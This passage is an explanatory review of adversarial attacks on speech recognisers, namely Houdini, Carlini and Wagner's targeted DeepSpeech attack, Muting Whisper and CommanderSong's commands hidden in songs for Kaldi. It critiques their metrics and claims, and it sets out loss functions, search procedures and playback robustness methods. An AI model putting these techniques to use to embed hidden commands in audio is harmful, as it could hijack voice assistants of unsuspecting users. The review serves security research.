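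This also depends on how the score is defined. In a published review for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Houdini* (2017), one reviewer complained that the term "score" was unclear. For speech, Cisse's group defined it as the sum over all alignments of a text. If this sum is an ordinary probability, "Forty Two" has almost none when the recording contains a long sentence, and the gradient towards it disappears. If it is the logarithm of that probability, the margin can run into the hundreds, and e^(−δ²/2) rounds to zero on a computer. The group noted that the exponential is close to one when the two scores are close, which they hardly are here. The group may have rescaled the scores or left out the factor, but did not describe doing so.

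The same reviewer found that Houdini had a clear advantage over the training loss in speech but only a small one in the image tasks, which were locating people's joints and labelling every pixel.

### The listening test and the missing waveform

Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test with about 100 listeners and 100 altered recordings to find out whether people could hear the attack. The listener hears two clips, A and B, one original and one altered, and then has to say which of them a third clip, X, repeats. This is a demanding standard for an attacker, because a listener who notices any difference, even a faint click, can answer correctly without understanding a word.

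Listeners were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they could not hear the difference, they heard it in about 7% of trials. Cisse and colleagues' conclusion that the altered recordings were not statistically distinguishable from the originals is doubtful. At least nine people judged each recording, giving at least 900 answers. If those answers were independent, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance only about once in 40 such tests. Since the same people and clips recur, the true uncertainty is larger, so the result is best described as borderline, though the difference was clearly hard to hear. The group did not say which of the four levels of ε the clips came from, so the listening test cannot be matched to any row of the table.

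A larger gap concerns the audio. The network receives spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency in 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. The gradient therefore leads to a changed spectrogram. To turn it into sound, the group had to supply the phases, which this kind of spectrogram leaves out. Neighbouring windows also share 15 milliseconds of sound and must be consistent where they overlap. Gong and Poellabauer point out that this makes it difficult to rebuild a waveform after changing the spectrogram, because there may be no waveform that fits it exactly.

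Cisse and colleagues do not describe how they reconstructed the audio. The reviewer who had asked about the score also listened to the audio files submitted with the paper and heard buzzing and other artefacts at the frame edges. The reviewer suspected poor phase estimates and suggested Griffin-Lim, a standard method for estimating phase.

A reviewer noticed a buzz in the altered recordings, which is hard to reconcile with a listening test in which people did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that the group also reconstructed the originals, so both versions buzzed. Three of the researchers and a colleague did this in a later study, *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018), where they reconstructed waveforms from perturbed acoustic features and reconstructed the unaltered recordings too, for reference. If the Houdini test used the same procedure,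 it measured whether people could hear the perturbation on top of the buzz, not whether an altered recording would pass for an untouched one.

The missing step also affects how to interpret the error rates. If the group fed the changed spectrograms straight into the network, the table reports error rates for inputs that a real sound file might never produce. If they rebuilt the sound and computed new spectrograms from it, the results would be stronger evidence, because the perturbation would have survived the conversion. Readers also cannot convert ε into decibels of relative distortion, because it limits the change to a spectrogram whose scale is not stated.

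### Playing the recordings to Google Voice

Cisse and colleagues also played original and altered recordings in front of an Android phone running Google Voice. This over-the-air attack was black-box, because they had computed the perturbations on their own network and had no access to Google's. They report that Google Voice transcribed almost all the originals correctly but largely failed on the altered versions, and conclude that adversarial examples for speech transfer between models.

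The Houdini paper gives two examples and no success rate. In one, Google Voice transcribed "rest I'm just not sure" instead of "recite a poem does not show". In the other, "her bearing was graceful and animated" became "Mary was grateful then admitted". Counting the errors by hand shows that the word error rate rose from 12% to 65% in the first example and from 20% to 84% in the second. The group did not report how many recordings they tried or how they chose these two.

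Rebuilding the sound may have caused the errors here too. If the originals were untouched recordings and the altered versions had gone through a poor conversion, Google Voice may have struggled with the buzz from the conversion rather than with the perturbation. The group does not report testing rebuilt recordings without the perturbation, which would have separated the two effects. It also does not report testing random noise of the same strength, which would have shown whether the perturbation disrupted Google Voice more than ordinary noise.

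### Phrases that had to sound alike

All these attacks were untargeted. The rival transcription was "Forty Two", but the group counted any rise in the error rate as a success. In one example, a sentence about Saint Francis Xavier came out as "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". Errors like this disrupt dictation but don't let an attacker control a phone.

For targeted attacks, the group replaced "Forty Two" with a phrase of their choice and took many steps, each starting from the previous result. The output moved towards the phrase when it sounded similar to the recording, but when it sounded very different, the network made mistakes that did not necessarily resemble the phrase.

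Even then, the transcriptions only loosely matched the target phrases. The group tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a word error rate of 60% against the target. In their other example, the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" and the result was "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser", an error rate of 125%. Neither would count as a success under Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule.

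Cisse and colleagues remark that targeted attacks seem much harder in speech than in their image tasks, but do not analyse why. The loss may be partly responsible. A phrase that sounds nothing like the recording starts with a very low score and thus a large margin δ. The factor e^(−δ²/2) falls quickly as the margin grows, from 0.14 at a margin of 2 to about 0.000004 at a margin of 5. An attacker who includes this factor therefore has almost no gradient towards a distant phrase, while a similar-sounding one starts close enough for the gradient to be useful.

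Carlini and Wagner still called Houdini the state of the art in targeted attacks on speech recognition, and they set out to remove its restriction to similar-sounding phrases. Under that restriction, an attacker could garble the transcript of a recording of someone reading aloud but could not make a recogniser transcribe it as an unrelated command.

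## Any phrase from any recording: the attack on DeepSpeech, 2018

In January 2018 Carlini and Wagner made Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases unrelated to what the speaker said. Houdini had been limited to phrases that sounded like the recording. In an example from their talk, DeepSpeech transcribes a recording as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table". With a perturbation added, it transcribes the same recording as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "the best of times" to "the epoch of incredulity".

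### Replacing a condition with a loss

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation δ that changes the transcript of a carrier x to a target t:

minimise dBₓ(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

Here dBₓ(δ) is the relative distortion and C is the whole recogniser, including its decoder. The altered samples must also stay between −32,768 and 32,768, roughly the range of a 16-bit sound file.

Gradient descent does not work well on this problem because the condition, like the word error rate, gives it no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner had met the same difficulty with image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they replaced the condition with a penalty. For speech this gives

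minimise dBₓ(δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

The loss ℓ should be at most zero if and only if the output is the target. The constant c sets how much the transcript matters compared with the size of the perturbation. In the image experiments on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and it always succeeded with c above 1 but made larger changes than necessary. The best choice was often the smallest c that worked.

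A suitable ℓ is easy to write down for an image classifier, which gives every label a score, but harder for a speech recogniser, which has a decoder between the network's probabilities and the text. Carlini and Wagner began with the CTC loss, which meets half of the requirement. If the loss is zero, the target has a probability of one and DeepSpeech must output it, but DeepSpeech can also output the target when the loss is well above zero.

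If the network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.95 in each of the 200 frames of a four-second recording, greedy decoding produces the target without a mistake. But the probability of this alignment is only 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, which on its own would mean a CTC loss of about 10. Other alignments of the same text lower the loss somewhat. In one recording that Carlini and Wagner examined, the transcript was correct only once the loss fell below 10. An attacker who keeps lowering the loss beyond that point still has a working perturbation, but probably a louder one than necessary.

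Measuring the perturbation by its peak caused a second problem. Only the largest sample affects the peak, so the derivative is zero for all the others, and as soon as the search shrinks that sample, another becomes the largest. Carlini and Wagner found that such a search often oscillates around a solution without settling. They therefore solved a different problem:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

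The term |δ|² is the sum of the squares of all the perturbation's samples, and it pulls each one towards zero in proportion to its size. The peak now appears only in the cap τ. The search runs as follows:

1. Set τ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Take one step of gradient descent on all the samples together. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a common variant that adapts its step sizes as it goes.
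3. Cut off any part of the perturbation that exceeds the cap.
4. When DeepSpeech outputs exactly the target, save the perturbation, lower τ and continue from there.
5. Stop when the search can no longer find a solution under the cap, or after 5,000 steps.

Carlini and Wagner later released a program that shows one way to carry out step 4, though it differs from the one they used for their published results. Every ten iterations, it compares the transcript with the target. If they match, it lowers the cap by a fifth, or about 2 decibels. If the perturbation's peak is already below the cap, the program first lowers the cap to that peak. Fourteen cuts of a fifth reduce a cap of 2,000 units to below 100.

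*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) describes a simpler version, in which the attacker fixes a limit on the perturbation's total size and minimises only the CTC loss within that limit.

Gradient descent produces fractional sample values, but a 16-bit audio file stores whole numbers, so the values have to be rounded. Carlini and Wagner said in their talk that they had to add some random noise during the search so that the attack would still work after rounding. Without the noise, the perturbation fitted the exact fractional values too closely.

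### From the loss back to the samples

To change the audio, the attacker needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each sample, which means working backwards through the network and the MFCC computation. The released program contains a copy of DeepSpeech's feature extraction, rewritten in TensorFlow, the software library that runs the network. TensorFlow records every operation and can calculate the derivatives automatically.

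This version starts a new 512-sample window every 320 samples and computes 26 numbers for each window. That is about twelve new samples per number, the same ratio as in Sphinx, so the attacker has just as much freedom. Filtering, fading, the Fourier transform, the sums over mel bands and the cosine transform are linear, so their derivatives are fixed weights. The other two steps, squaring and taking the logarithm, also have simple derivatives.

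Because of the logarithm, an attacker can change the features considerably by adding a faint sound where the carrier is quiet. If a band has an energy of 1, adding another unit raises its logarithm by 0.69, but if the band has an energy of 100, the same unit raises it by only 0.01. But people are also more likely to notice a sound added where the carrier is quiet.

Carlini and Wagner optimised all the samples of a recording together, whereas the attack on Sphinx had fixed one frame before moving on to the next. Neighbouring windows in DeepSpeech share 192 samples, and the released program gives the network nine frames of context on either side of each frame, so the input for one output symbol covers about 0.4 seconds of sound. The network is also recurrent and passes information along the recording in both directions. A sample near the end can therefore affect a letter near the beginning,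 and an attacker who worked from left to right would have to settle the early letters before knowing how later sound would affect them.

Because the search works on the whole recording, it can also adjust where each letter falls. The CTC loss includes every alignment of the target, and its gradient gives the most weight to those that are already most probable. If the carrier contains a sound that suits one of the target's letters, the search can use that sound where it occurs.

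### A loss that stops at the winning letter

The CTC loss always rewards a higher probability for the target, including for letters that DeepSpeech already gets right. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the output is "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but minimising the CTC loss also raises the probability of the "A".

Suppose this recording had only four frames. Each letter would then need its own frame, so the target would have one possible alignment, and the CTC loss would be the sum of the four negative logarithms:

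| Target letter | Its probability | Strongest rival's probability | Contribution to CTC loss | Contribution to second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.55 (X) | 1.20 | 0.25 |

Nearly half of the CTC loss comes from the three letters that are already right. The last column shows the loss that Carlini and Wagner designed to avoid this waste. For each frame it is

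ℓ = max(highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the target symbol, 0)

This kind of function is called a hinge. It falls as the target symbol's score approaches the highest score among the other symbols, and it is zero once the target symbol scores highest, so raising that score further does not help the search.

Carlini and Wagner print the two terms in the opposite order in both the preprint and the published workshop paper. As printed, the loss would be zero while another symbol scored higher than the target and positive once the target scored highest, so minimising it would work against the attack. Their explanation in words fits only the order given here, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also uses.

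The hinge loss compares symbols frame by frame, so the attacker must first decide which symbol belongs in which frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long. Carlini and Wagner instead ran the CTC attack first and took the most probable symbol in each frame of the result as their alignment. They then ran a second search with the hinge loss, starting from the perturbation the CTC attack had produced.

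They also replaced the single constant c with a separate one for each frame:

minimise |δ|² + Σ (over frames i) cᵢ · ℓᵢ such that dBₓ(δ) < τ

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, which makes it larger than necessary for the rest. With separate constants, the attacker can use large values only for the characters that need them.

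### Results on a thousand targets

Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech. For each recording they chose ten wrong transcriptions at random as targets, excluding any that DeepSpeech could not output, such as text with more characters than the recording had frames. The attack with the CTC loss succeeded for all 1,000 pairs of recordings and targets, with a mean relative distortion of −31 decibels. A perturbation at that level has a peak 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%, of the recording's peak.

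The success rate is less informative than the distortion. The search begins with a high cap on distortion and lowers it only after a success, so a difficult pair results in a louder perturbation instead of a failure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Carlini and Wagner wrote with Anish Athalye, treats a success rate below 100% when distortion is unlimited as a sign that an attack is not working properly. The distortion varied widely between pairs, with a 95% interval from −45 decibels, where the perturbation's peak is about 0.6% of the carrier's, to −15 decibels, where it is about 18%.

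Longer target phrases needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 decibels per extra character. Fifty more characters would add 5 decibels, making the perturbation's peak about 1.8 times as high. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects seemed roughly to cancel out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

The second loss lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 decibels, which cuts the perturbation's peak by more than half, to about 1.3% of the carrier's. However, these perturbations reliably fool only a greedy decoder. The hinge makes the target's symbols score highest in each frame of one alignment, perhaps by very little, but beam search adds up many alignments, and another text may have a higher total. Carlini and Wagner report that with beam search the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but did not match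 it exactly. This counts as a failure under their exact-match rule, so the 100% success at −31 decibels and the mean of −38 come from different attacks.

Computing one perturbation took about an hour on a single graphics card. Computing ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each, although each one still needed separate fine-tuning at the end.

### Fast text, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 a second. Carlini and Wagner produced text at this rate with a mean distortion of −18 decibels. With one character for every frame, the target has only one possible alignment, so they could use the hinge loss without running the CTC attack first.

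At this speed a short clip can hold a long command. The phrase "okay google browse to evil dot com", one of the targets on Carlini and Wagner's page of samples, has 34 letters and spaces. With one more frame for the blank that separates the two o's in "google", it needs 35 frames, or 0.7 seconds. The Dickens passage has 164 letters and spaces and would fit into less than 3.5 seconds, though a person would need about 15 seconds to read it aloud.

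The attack also works on music. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music, with sentences from Common Voice as targets. They used the same method, but with 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and the mean distortion was −20 decibels. In one of their samples, DeepSpeech transcribes nothing from the original few seconds of a Bach cello suite, but transcribes the altered version as "speech can be embedded in music". This partly answers a question from the 2016 work on hidden commands about whether music could disguise a command. The result applies only to sound that reaches the recogniser as a file.

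An attacker can also aim for an empty transcript. Using the empty phrase as the target works without any modification, but Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces. Their loss for this is

ℓ = Σ (over frames) max(highest probability of any other symbol − higher of the probabilities of blank and space, 0)

(The printed formula again has the two terms the wrong way round.) With a distortion below −45 decibels, they could silence any phrase.

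Silencing speech takes little distortion, which helps to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long sentence contains many sounds, and the attacker can silence those that the target does not need. For example, suppressing parts of "without the dataset" could leave "with data". A short recording contains fewer sounds, so the perturbation has to supply the missing ones. This may also explain why attacks on music need more distortion, since music contains no speech sounds.

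The Gradient suggested a benign use for this attack, a device that emits soft noise so that automatic surveillance transcribes nearby conversations as silence. Carlini and Wagner's method can't do this, because it needs the complete recording before it can compute the perturbation. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a way round this for Whisper, a later recogniser that writes its text piece by piece and ends with a special end-of-text marker. The attacker computes one short segment of sound to place before any speech, choosing the segment that maximises

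∏ (over training recordings) Pr(the first output is the end marker | segment followed by recording)

If the marker comes first, Whisper stops without transcribing anything. The attacker can prepare the segment in advance because it does not depend on what the speaker will say.

### How similar is "99.9% similar"?

Carlini and Wagner claim in their abstract that, given any waveform, they can produce another that is "over 99.9% similar". They do not define similarity, and their mean distortion of −31 decibels fits the claim only if similarity is measured by power. At that distortion, the perturbation's peak amplitude is 2.8% of the carrier's. Power grows with the square of amplitude, and the square of 2.8% is about 0.08%, which makes the two waveforms 99.92% similar. Measured by amplitude, they are 97.2% similar, and reaching 99.9% would require a peak 0.1% as high as the carrier's, or −60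 decibels.

| Attack | Relative distortion | Peak compared with carrier | Similarity by squared peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as target | below −45 dB | under 0.6% | over 99.99% |
| Speech, second loss | −38 dB | 1.3% | 99.98% |
| Speech, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% | 99.92% |
| Music as carrier | −20 dB | 10% | 99.0% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% | 98.4% |

Even on the favourable reading, the claim holds for an average speech recording but not for all audio. At −15 decibels, the loud end of the 95% interval, similarity falls to 96.8%.

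Comparing peaks also makes the perturbation seem quieter than it is relative to the speech. Speech reaches its peak only occasionally, while a perturbation under a cap tends to be present throughout the recording. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) accounts for this by comparing average power. For example, if the average level of the speech is 14 decibels below its peak and that of the perturbation is 6 decibels below its own, a difference of 31 decibels between the peaks shrinks to 23 decibels between the averages.

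None of these figures measures whether people notice the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner did not run a listening test. They called the perturbation nearly inaudible and compared 31 decibels to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, but people can hear such noise, especially when nobody is talking. On their samples page, they describe the difference between two clips as subtle and advise visitors to listen closely for it. The Gradient went further and described the altered audio as identical to the original.

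*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 perturbations as very quiet but audible. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, lists a maximum change of 100 units per sample for Carlini and Wagner's attack and calls 500 units fairly perceptible. In a recording with a peak of 8,000, these correspond to relative distortions of −38 and −24 decibels. The perturbations that carried music or very fast text had higher distortions than either, so listeners would probably notice many of them.

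### Why a single step fails

In a targeted attack on speech, the fast gradient sign method would take a single step, moving every audio sample by the same small amount, up or down, whichever lowers the loss for the target phrase. The method relies on the loss changing almost linearly, so that the slope at the starting point still holds some distance away. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial images to this near-linearity in neural networks. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could make a transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen phrase.

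They measured the CTC loss of one recording along two paths of equal length. One path followed the signs of the gradient, and the other led towards an adversarial example they had already computed. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient's signs, but it soon levelled off far from a correct transcript. Along the other path it fell more slowly and eventually dropped below 10, where DeepSpeech produced the target phrase.

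Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the MFCC computation and to the many recurrent steps in the network. The squaring in the MFCCs alone is enough to make a single large step inaccurate. If a frequency has an amplitude of 0.1, its square is 0.01 and the slope there is 0.2. The slope predicts that raising the amplitude by 1 will add 0.2 to the square, but it actually adds 1.2, six times as much. Many such errors accumulate across frequencies and frames. They hardly matter in an untargeted attack, where any wrong letter is enough, but a chosen sentence requires the right symbol at every point of an alignment. An iterative attack can adjust its direction after each small step.

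Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that adversarial sounds differ from adversarial images. By the time of the talk, they emphasised the similarities, writing in their slides that most results on images hold for audio without much modification. The two statements are compatible, since the iterative method carried over to audio but the single-step method didn't.

### Noise, compression and playback

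The basic perturbations are fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that adding a little random noise to the altered recordings stopped DeepSpeech from outputting the target phrase, even when the noise was too weak to affect its transcripts of ordinary speech. This fragility is a side effect of making the perturbation as quiet as possible. The search stops close to the point where the attack would fail, so some letters may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and a small random change is enough to reverse their order.

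To make the attack more robust, they used expectation over transformations, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for images. The attacker chooses a distribution T of changes that may happen to the input on its way to the model, such as rotation, noise or different lighting, and looks for an input that works on average over all of them:

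maximise E[log Pr(target | r(x′))], with r drawn at random from T

E stands for the average over the random changes r. The attacker also limits how much the altered input differs from the original on average, after both have undergone the same change. Nobody can compute the average over all possible changes exactly, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker therefore draws a few random changes, computes the gradient for each and uses the mean. If the derivatives of the loss for one sample are −0.5, 0.1 and −0.8 under three different noises, their mean is −0.4, so the attacker raises the sample, even though this increases the loss under the second noise.

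Athalye and colleagues used the method to compute the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. An image classifier labelled the object a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in only two. They found that covering a wider range of changes generally requires a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner also had to make the perturbation louder, by about 10 decibels, to make their attack robust to random noise at −30 decibels. Added to the basic attack's average of −31 decibels, that increase gives about −21 decibels, or 9% of the carrier's peak.

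MP3 compression posed a different problem because the encoder saves space by rounding the strengths of the frequencies to a limited set of values. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would have no direction in which to change the samples. Carlini and Wagner used the straight-through estimator, which performs the real operation when computing the output but treats it as leaving its input unchanged when computing the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), by Bengio and colleagues, traces the method to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

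Suppose, for example, that a value of 3.4 rounds to 3, and at 3 the loss falls by 2 for every unit of increase. The true derivative through the rounding is zero. The estimator uses −2 instead, so a step of gradient descent might raise the value to 3.7, which rounds to 4 and lowers the loss.

In the released program's MP3 setting, each step of the search saves the current sound as an MP3, reads it back, runs DeepSpeech on it and applies the resulting gradient to the uncompressed samples. The individual gradients are probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes the same approach for JPEG compression of images, and warns that using simplified operations in the forward pass as well as the backward pass makes such attacks much weaker or useless. To survive MP3 compression, the added sound had to be about 15 decibels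 louder, which raises it from −31 to −16 decibels relative to the carrier, a peak about 16% as high as the carrier's.

These perturbations still worked only when DeepSpeech received the audio as a file. Carlini and Wagner state that their examples failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and therefore posed a limited threat in practice. Echo and a loudspeaker's frequency response change the sound in more complicated ways than random noise added to each sample. Expectation over transformations could in principle handle such changes too, if the attacker could simulate them, but Carlini and Wagner did not try this.

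### Questions for later attacks

Carlini and Wagner left four questions open, the first being whether adversarial audio could still work when played through a speaker. They expected someone to solve this problem, because adversarial images had also worked only as digital files at first and later worked as printed photographs and physical objects.

They also asked whether a universal perturbation exists, a single sound that would make a recogniser output the target phrase when added to any recording. Each of their perturbations was made for one recording and one phrase, so an attacker could not add it to a live conversation. Other researchers had already found perturbations that cause errors on almost any image, but forcing a recogniser to output a chosen sentence is harder than causing an error.

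Third, they asked whether one perturbation could make several recognisers output the target phrase. If so, an attacker could compute it on an open-source system and use it against a commercial one whose parameters are secret. Houdini's two examples with Google Voice had suggested that errors can transfer between recognisers, but no one had shown this for a phrase of the attacker's choice.

The fourth question was which defences developed for images would protect speech recognisers. According to Carlini and Wagner's slides, the successful attacks on traditional recognisers had used newly made sounds, and at the time of the talk nobody had shown a perturbation attack on a system without neural networks. It was therefore unclear whether small perturbations exploited a weakness of neural networks in particular or of speech recognition in general.

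## Voice commands inside songs: CommanderSong and Kaldi, 2018

Carlini and Wagner's altered music worked only when DeepSpeech received it as a file. At about the same time, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to hide commands in music that would still work when played through a loudspeaker. In *CommanderSong*, they altered songs so that the open-source recogniser Kaldi transcribed a few seconds of them as commands such as "Echo open the front door".

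### Why songs, and why Kaldi

The group chose songs mainly for their reach. An ultrasonic command needs special equipment close to the victim, while people play music on their own devices all day, from the radio, streaming services and YouTube. Listeners also expect a song to be a busy mixture of sounds. The group picked songs at random but advised against any whose lyrics resemble the command, because a song containing the words "open the door" would reveal the attack.

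The group favoured preserving the music when it conflicted with getting the command recognised. They reasoned that an attacker can repeat a short command several times in a song and needs only one copy to work, though each copy also gives the listener another chance to notice it.

Kaldi uses a neural network to score the states of an HMM. The earlier attack on Sphinx targeted the centres of bell curves, which this network doesn't have. Yuan and colleagues chose Kaldi because it was popular with researchers, and attacked its ASpIRE Chain Model, a pretrained English model released in October 2016. They knew of no commercial voice assistant built on Kaldi, but Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, examined part of the software in an Amazon Echo and concluded that the Echo uses Kaldi.

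### A label for every frame

Kaldi's network outputs a matrix of probabilities, with a row for each frame and a column for each type of speech sound. Each column is numbered with a pdf-id ("pdf" stands for "probability density function"). According to *HMM topology and transition modeling*, a page of Kaldi's documentation, a system normally has several thousand pdf-ids. It needs so many because a phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbours.

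Different phonemes can share a pdf-id, so Kaldi also numbers the transitions between HMM states. Each number, called a transition-id, identifies a phoneme, a transition and a pdf-id. When Kaldi recognises a recording, it finds a sequence of transition-ids, and an attacker can look up the pdf-id for each one.

Yuan and colleagues did this with the word "Echo". Its three phonemes have these labels:

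| Phoneme | Pdf-id of first frame | Pdf-id of any further frames |
|---|---|---|
| "e" | 6383 | 5760 |
| "k" | 6673 | 3787 |
| "o" | 5316 | 8335 |

In their recording the "e" lasted ten frames, so its sequence was 6383 followed by nine repetitions of 5760. Kaldi's chain models give repeated frames a separate label. The transitions the group lists also allow a phoneme to end after its first frame, so the HMM itself hardly restricts how short a phoneme can be.

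### Making the song match the command

The attack begins with a clean recording of the command, which can come from a speech synthesiser. Kaldi transcribes it, and the attacker extracts the sequence of pdf-ids, b. The attacker then changes the song until Kaldi's network produces the same sequence.

Copying every frame of the command would change more of the song than necessary. Yuan and colleagues say that people typically need six or more frames to make out a phoneme but most recognisers only three or four, so they shortened b by removing repeated frames. With four frames per phoneme, the target for "Echo" would be

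6383, 5760, 5760, 5760, 6673, 3787, 3787, 3787, 5316, 8335, 8335, 8335

Carlini and colleagues had used the same weakness against Sphinx. The command took up only four or five seconds in the middle of each 20-second clip that Yuan's group later played to listeners, and the rest of the song did not have to match anything.

If x is the song, δ the perturbation and g(x) the sequence of most probable pdf-ids, one for each frame, the attack is

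minimise ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁ such that |δ| ≤ l

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sequences. l is the largest change allowed to any sample.

Taken literally, this formula does not work with gradient descent. Suppose the target for four frames is 6383, 5760, 5760, 5760 and the altered song gives 6383, 5760, 2119, 5316. The distance is 0 + 0 + 3,641 + 444 = 4,085, but that number means little because pdf-ids are only names. A frame labelled 5761 would be 1 away from its target but might be a very different sound. The most probable label also has no useful derivative, for the same reason as word error rate.

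The paper does not explain how the group's program dealt with this. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a later study by several of the same researchers, used the same matching method with a loss based on the probability of the target labels, which does have a useful derivative. If the network gives label 2119 a probability of 0.5 in some frame and the target label 5760 only 0.1, the negative logarithm of the target's probability is 2.3. Raising that probability to 0.6 lowers the negative logarithm to 0.5 and makes 5760 the most probable label.

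The match does not have to be perfect, because Kaldi's decoder also uses a dictionary and statistics on which words tend to follow one another. But the attack takes the timing of the sounds from the recorded command, even if the song has a more suitable sound a few frames away. By contrast, the CTC loss used against DeepSpeech let the search adjust the timing.

### Noise that stands in for a loudspeaker

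Songs made this way typically failed when a loudspeaker played them. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a noise term n to the formula, now writing the perturbation as μ:

minimise ‖g(x + μ + n) − b‖₁

The attacker plays only x + μ. The search includes the noise so that the labels still match after playback changes the sound.

The group first measured n by playing several songs through their loudspeaker in a very quiet room, recording them, aligning each recording with the original by hand and subtracting one from the other. They used songs covering a wide range of frequencies, rather than silence, because the loudspeaker's noise may depend on the frequencies it is playing.

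The measured noise is specific to one loudspeaker and one microphone, and Yuan and colleagues note in their conference slides that an attacker needs access to both devices to record it. The measurement is also less direct than the playback loop for Sphinx, which corrected each frame of the command itself. The noise is measured as the difference between a song and its recording, so it includes echoes that would change with a different song.

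They then replaced the measurement with random numbers between −N and N, which are easy to generate and do not depend on the equipment. Random noise contains no information about loudspeakers or rooms, so it presumably helps in the same way as the noise in Carlini and Wagner's search, by making each target label outscore the alternatives by enough to withstand some distortion from playback.

Yuan and colleagues did not model the background noise of different places. They argued that a restaurant can be too noisy even for a spoken command, and that in homes and offices the devices cause most of the problems. They did not model echo separately either. *Imperio*, a 2019 attack on Kaldi, treats echo as the main obstacle and computes its perturbations for a range of simulated rooms.

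### Results on Kaldi

The group downloaded 26 songs and chose 12 commands, such as "Okay google good night" and "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment". They report putting every command into every song, which should give 312 altered songs, but mention only "more than 200". Kaldi transcribed all the commands correctly when it received the songs as files. Each altered song took one to two hours to make on a single graphics card. Commands with words such as "airplane" took longer, perhaps because these words were rare in Kaldi's training data.

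Yuan and colleagues measured the perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio, here the average power of the song divided by that of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. The average ratio for each command was between 14 and 18.6 decibels. From this, they conclude that the perturbation was less than 4% of the song and should be too slight to notice. The 4% refers to power, however, and at 14 decibels the perturbation's amplitude is about 20% of the song's.

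Schönherr and colleagues list 15.32 decibels for CommanderSong and 15.88 for the basic version of their attack on Kaldi, before they added a model of hearing. The 12 ratios in the CommanderSong paper average 15.85, so CommanderSong and the basic attack were about equally loud.

The playback test took place in a 16-by-8-metre meeting room. Three different loudspeakers played songs that each contained one of two commands, and an iPhone 6S recorded them from 1.5 metres away. The group then gave the recordings to Kaldi.

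| Loudspeaker | "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment" | "Okay google call one one zero one one nine one two zero" |
|---|---|---|
| JBL Clip 2 portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast speaker | 72% | 70% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 96% over the air, which is the best of these six results. Their average is 78%. These rates are the percentage of words in the command that Kaldi got right, whereas Carlini and Wagner required the whole phrase to be right. The telephone command has 12 words, so 96% means an average of about one wrong word in every two plays, and the laptop's 60% means nearly five wrong words per play. The paper does not report how often Kaldi transcribed a complete command or how many times the group played each song.

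Schönherr and colleagues criticised the attack because its settings had to be adjusted for particular loudspeakers and recorders. That criticism applies more to the measured noise than to the random noise, which worked to some extent with all three loudspeakers. But every test used the same phone and the same distance, and *Imperio* describes the attack as hard to reproduce systematically in a different environment.

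Making the commands robust to playback required a much stronger perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 15.8 decibels in the file version to 1.7 in the playback version for the credit card command, and from 14.8 to 1.3 for the telephone command. The perturbation had more than 20 times as much power and was almost as loud as the song, although Yuan and colleagues call it "slightly bigger".

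At such levels, simply mixing a spoken command into a song might work as well. Chen and colleagues tried this with commercial assistants in 2019. Mixtures with ratios between about −1 and 7 decibels triggered the assistants in two to nine out of ten plays, but 43% of listeners understood more than half of the command on first hearing. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the benefit of their method when songs are played over the air depends on whether listeners find its commands harder to understand.

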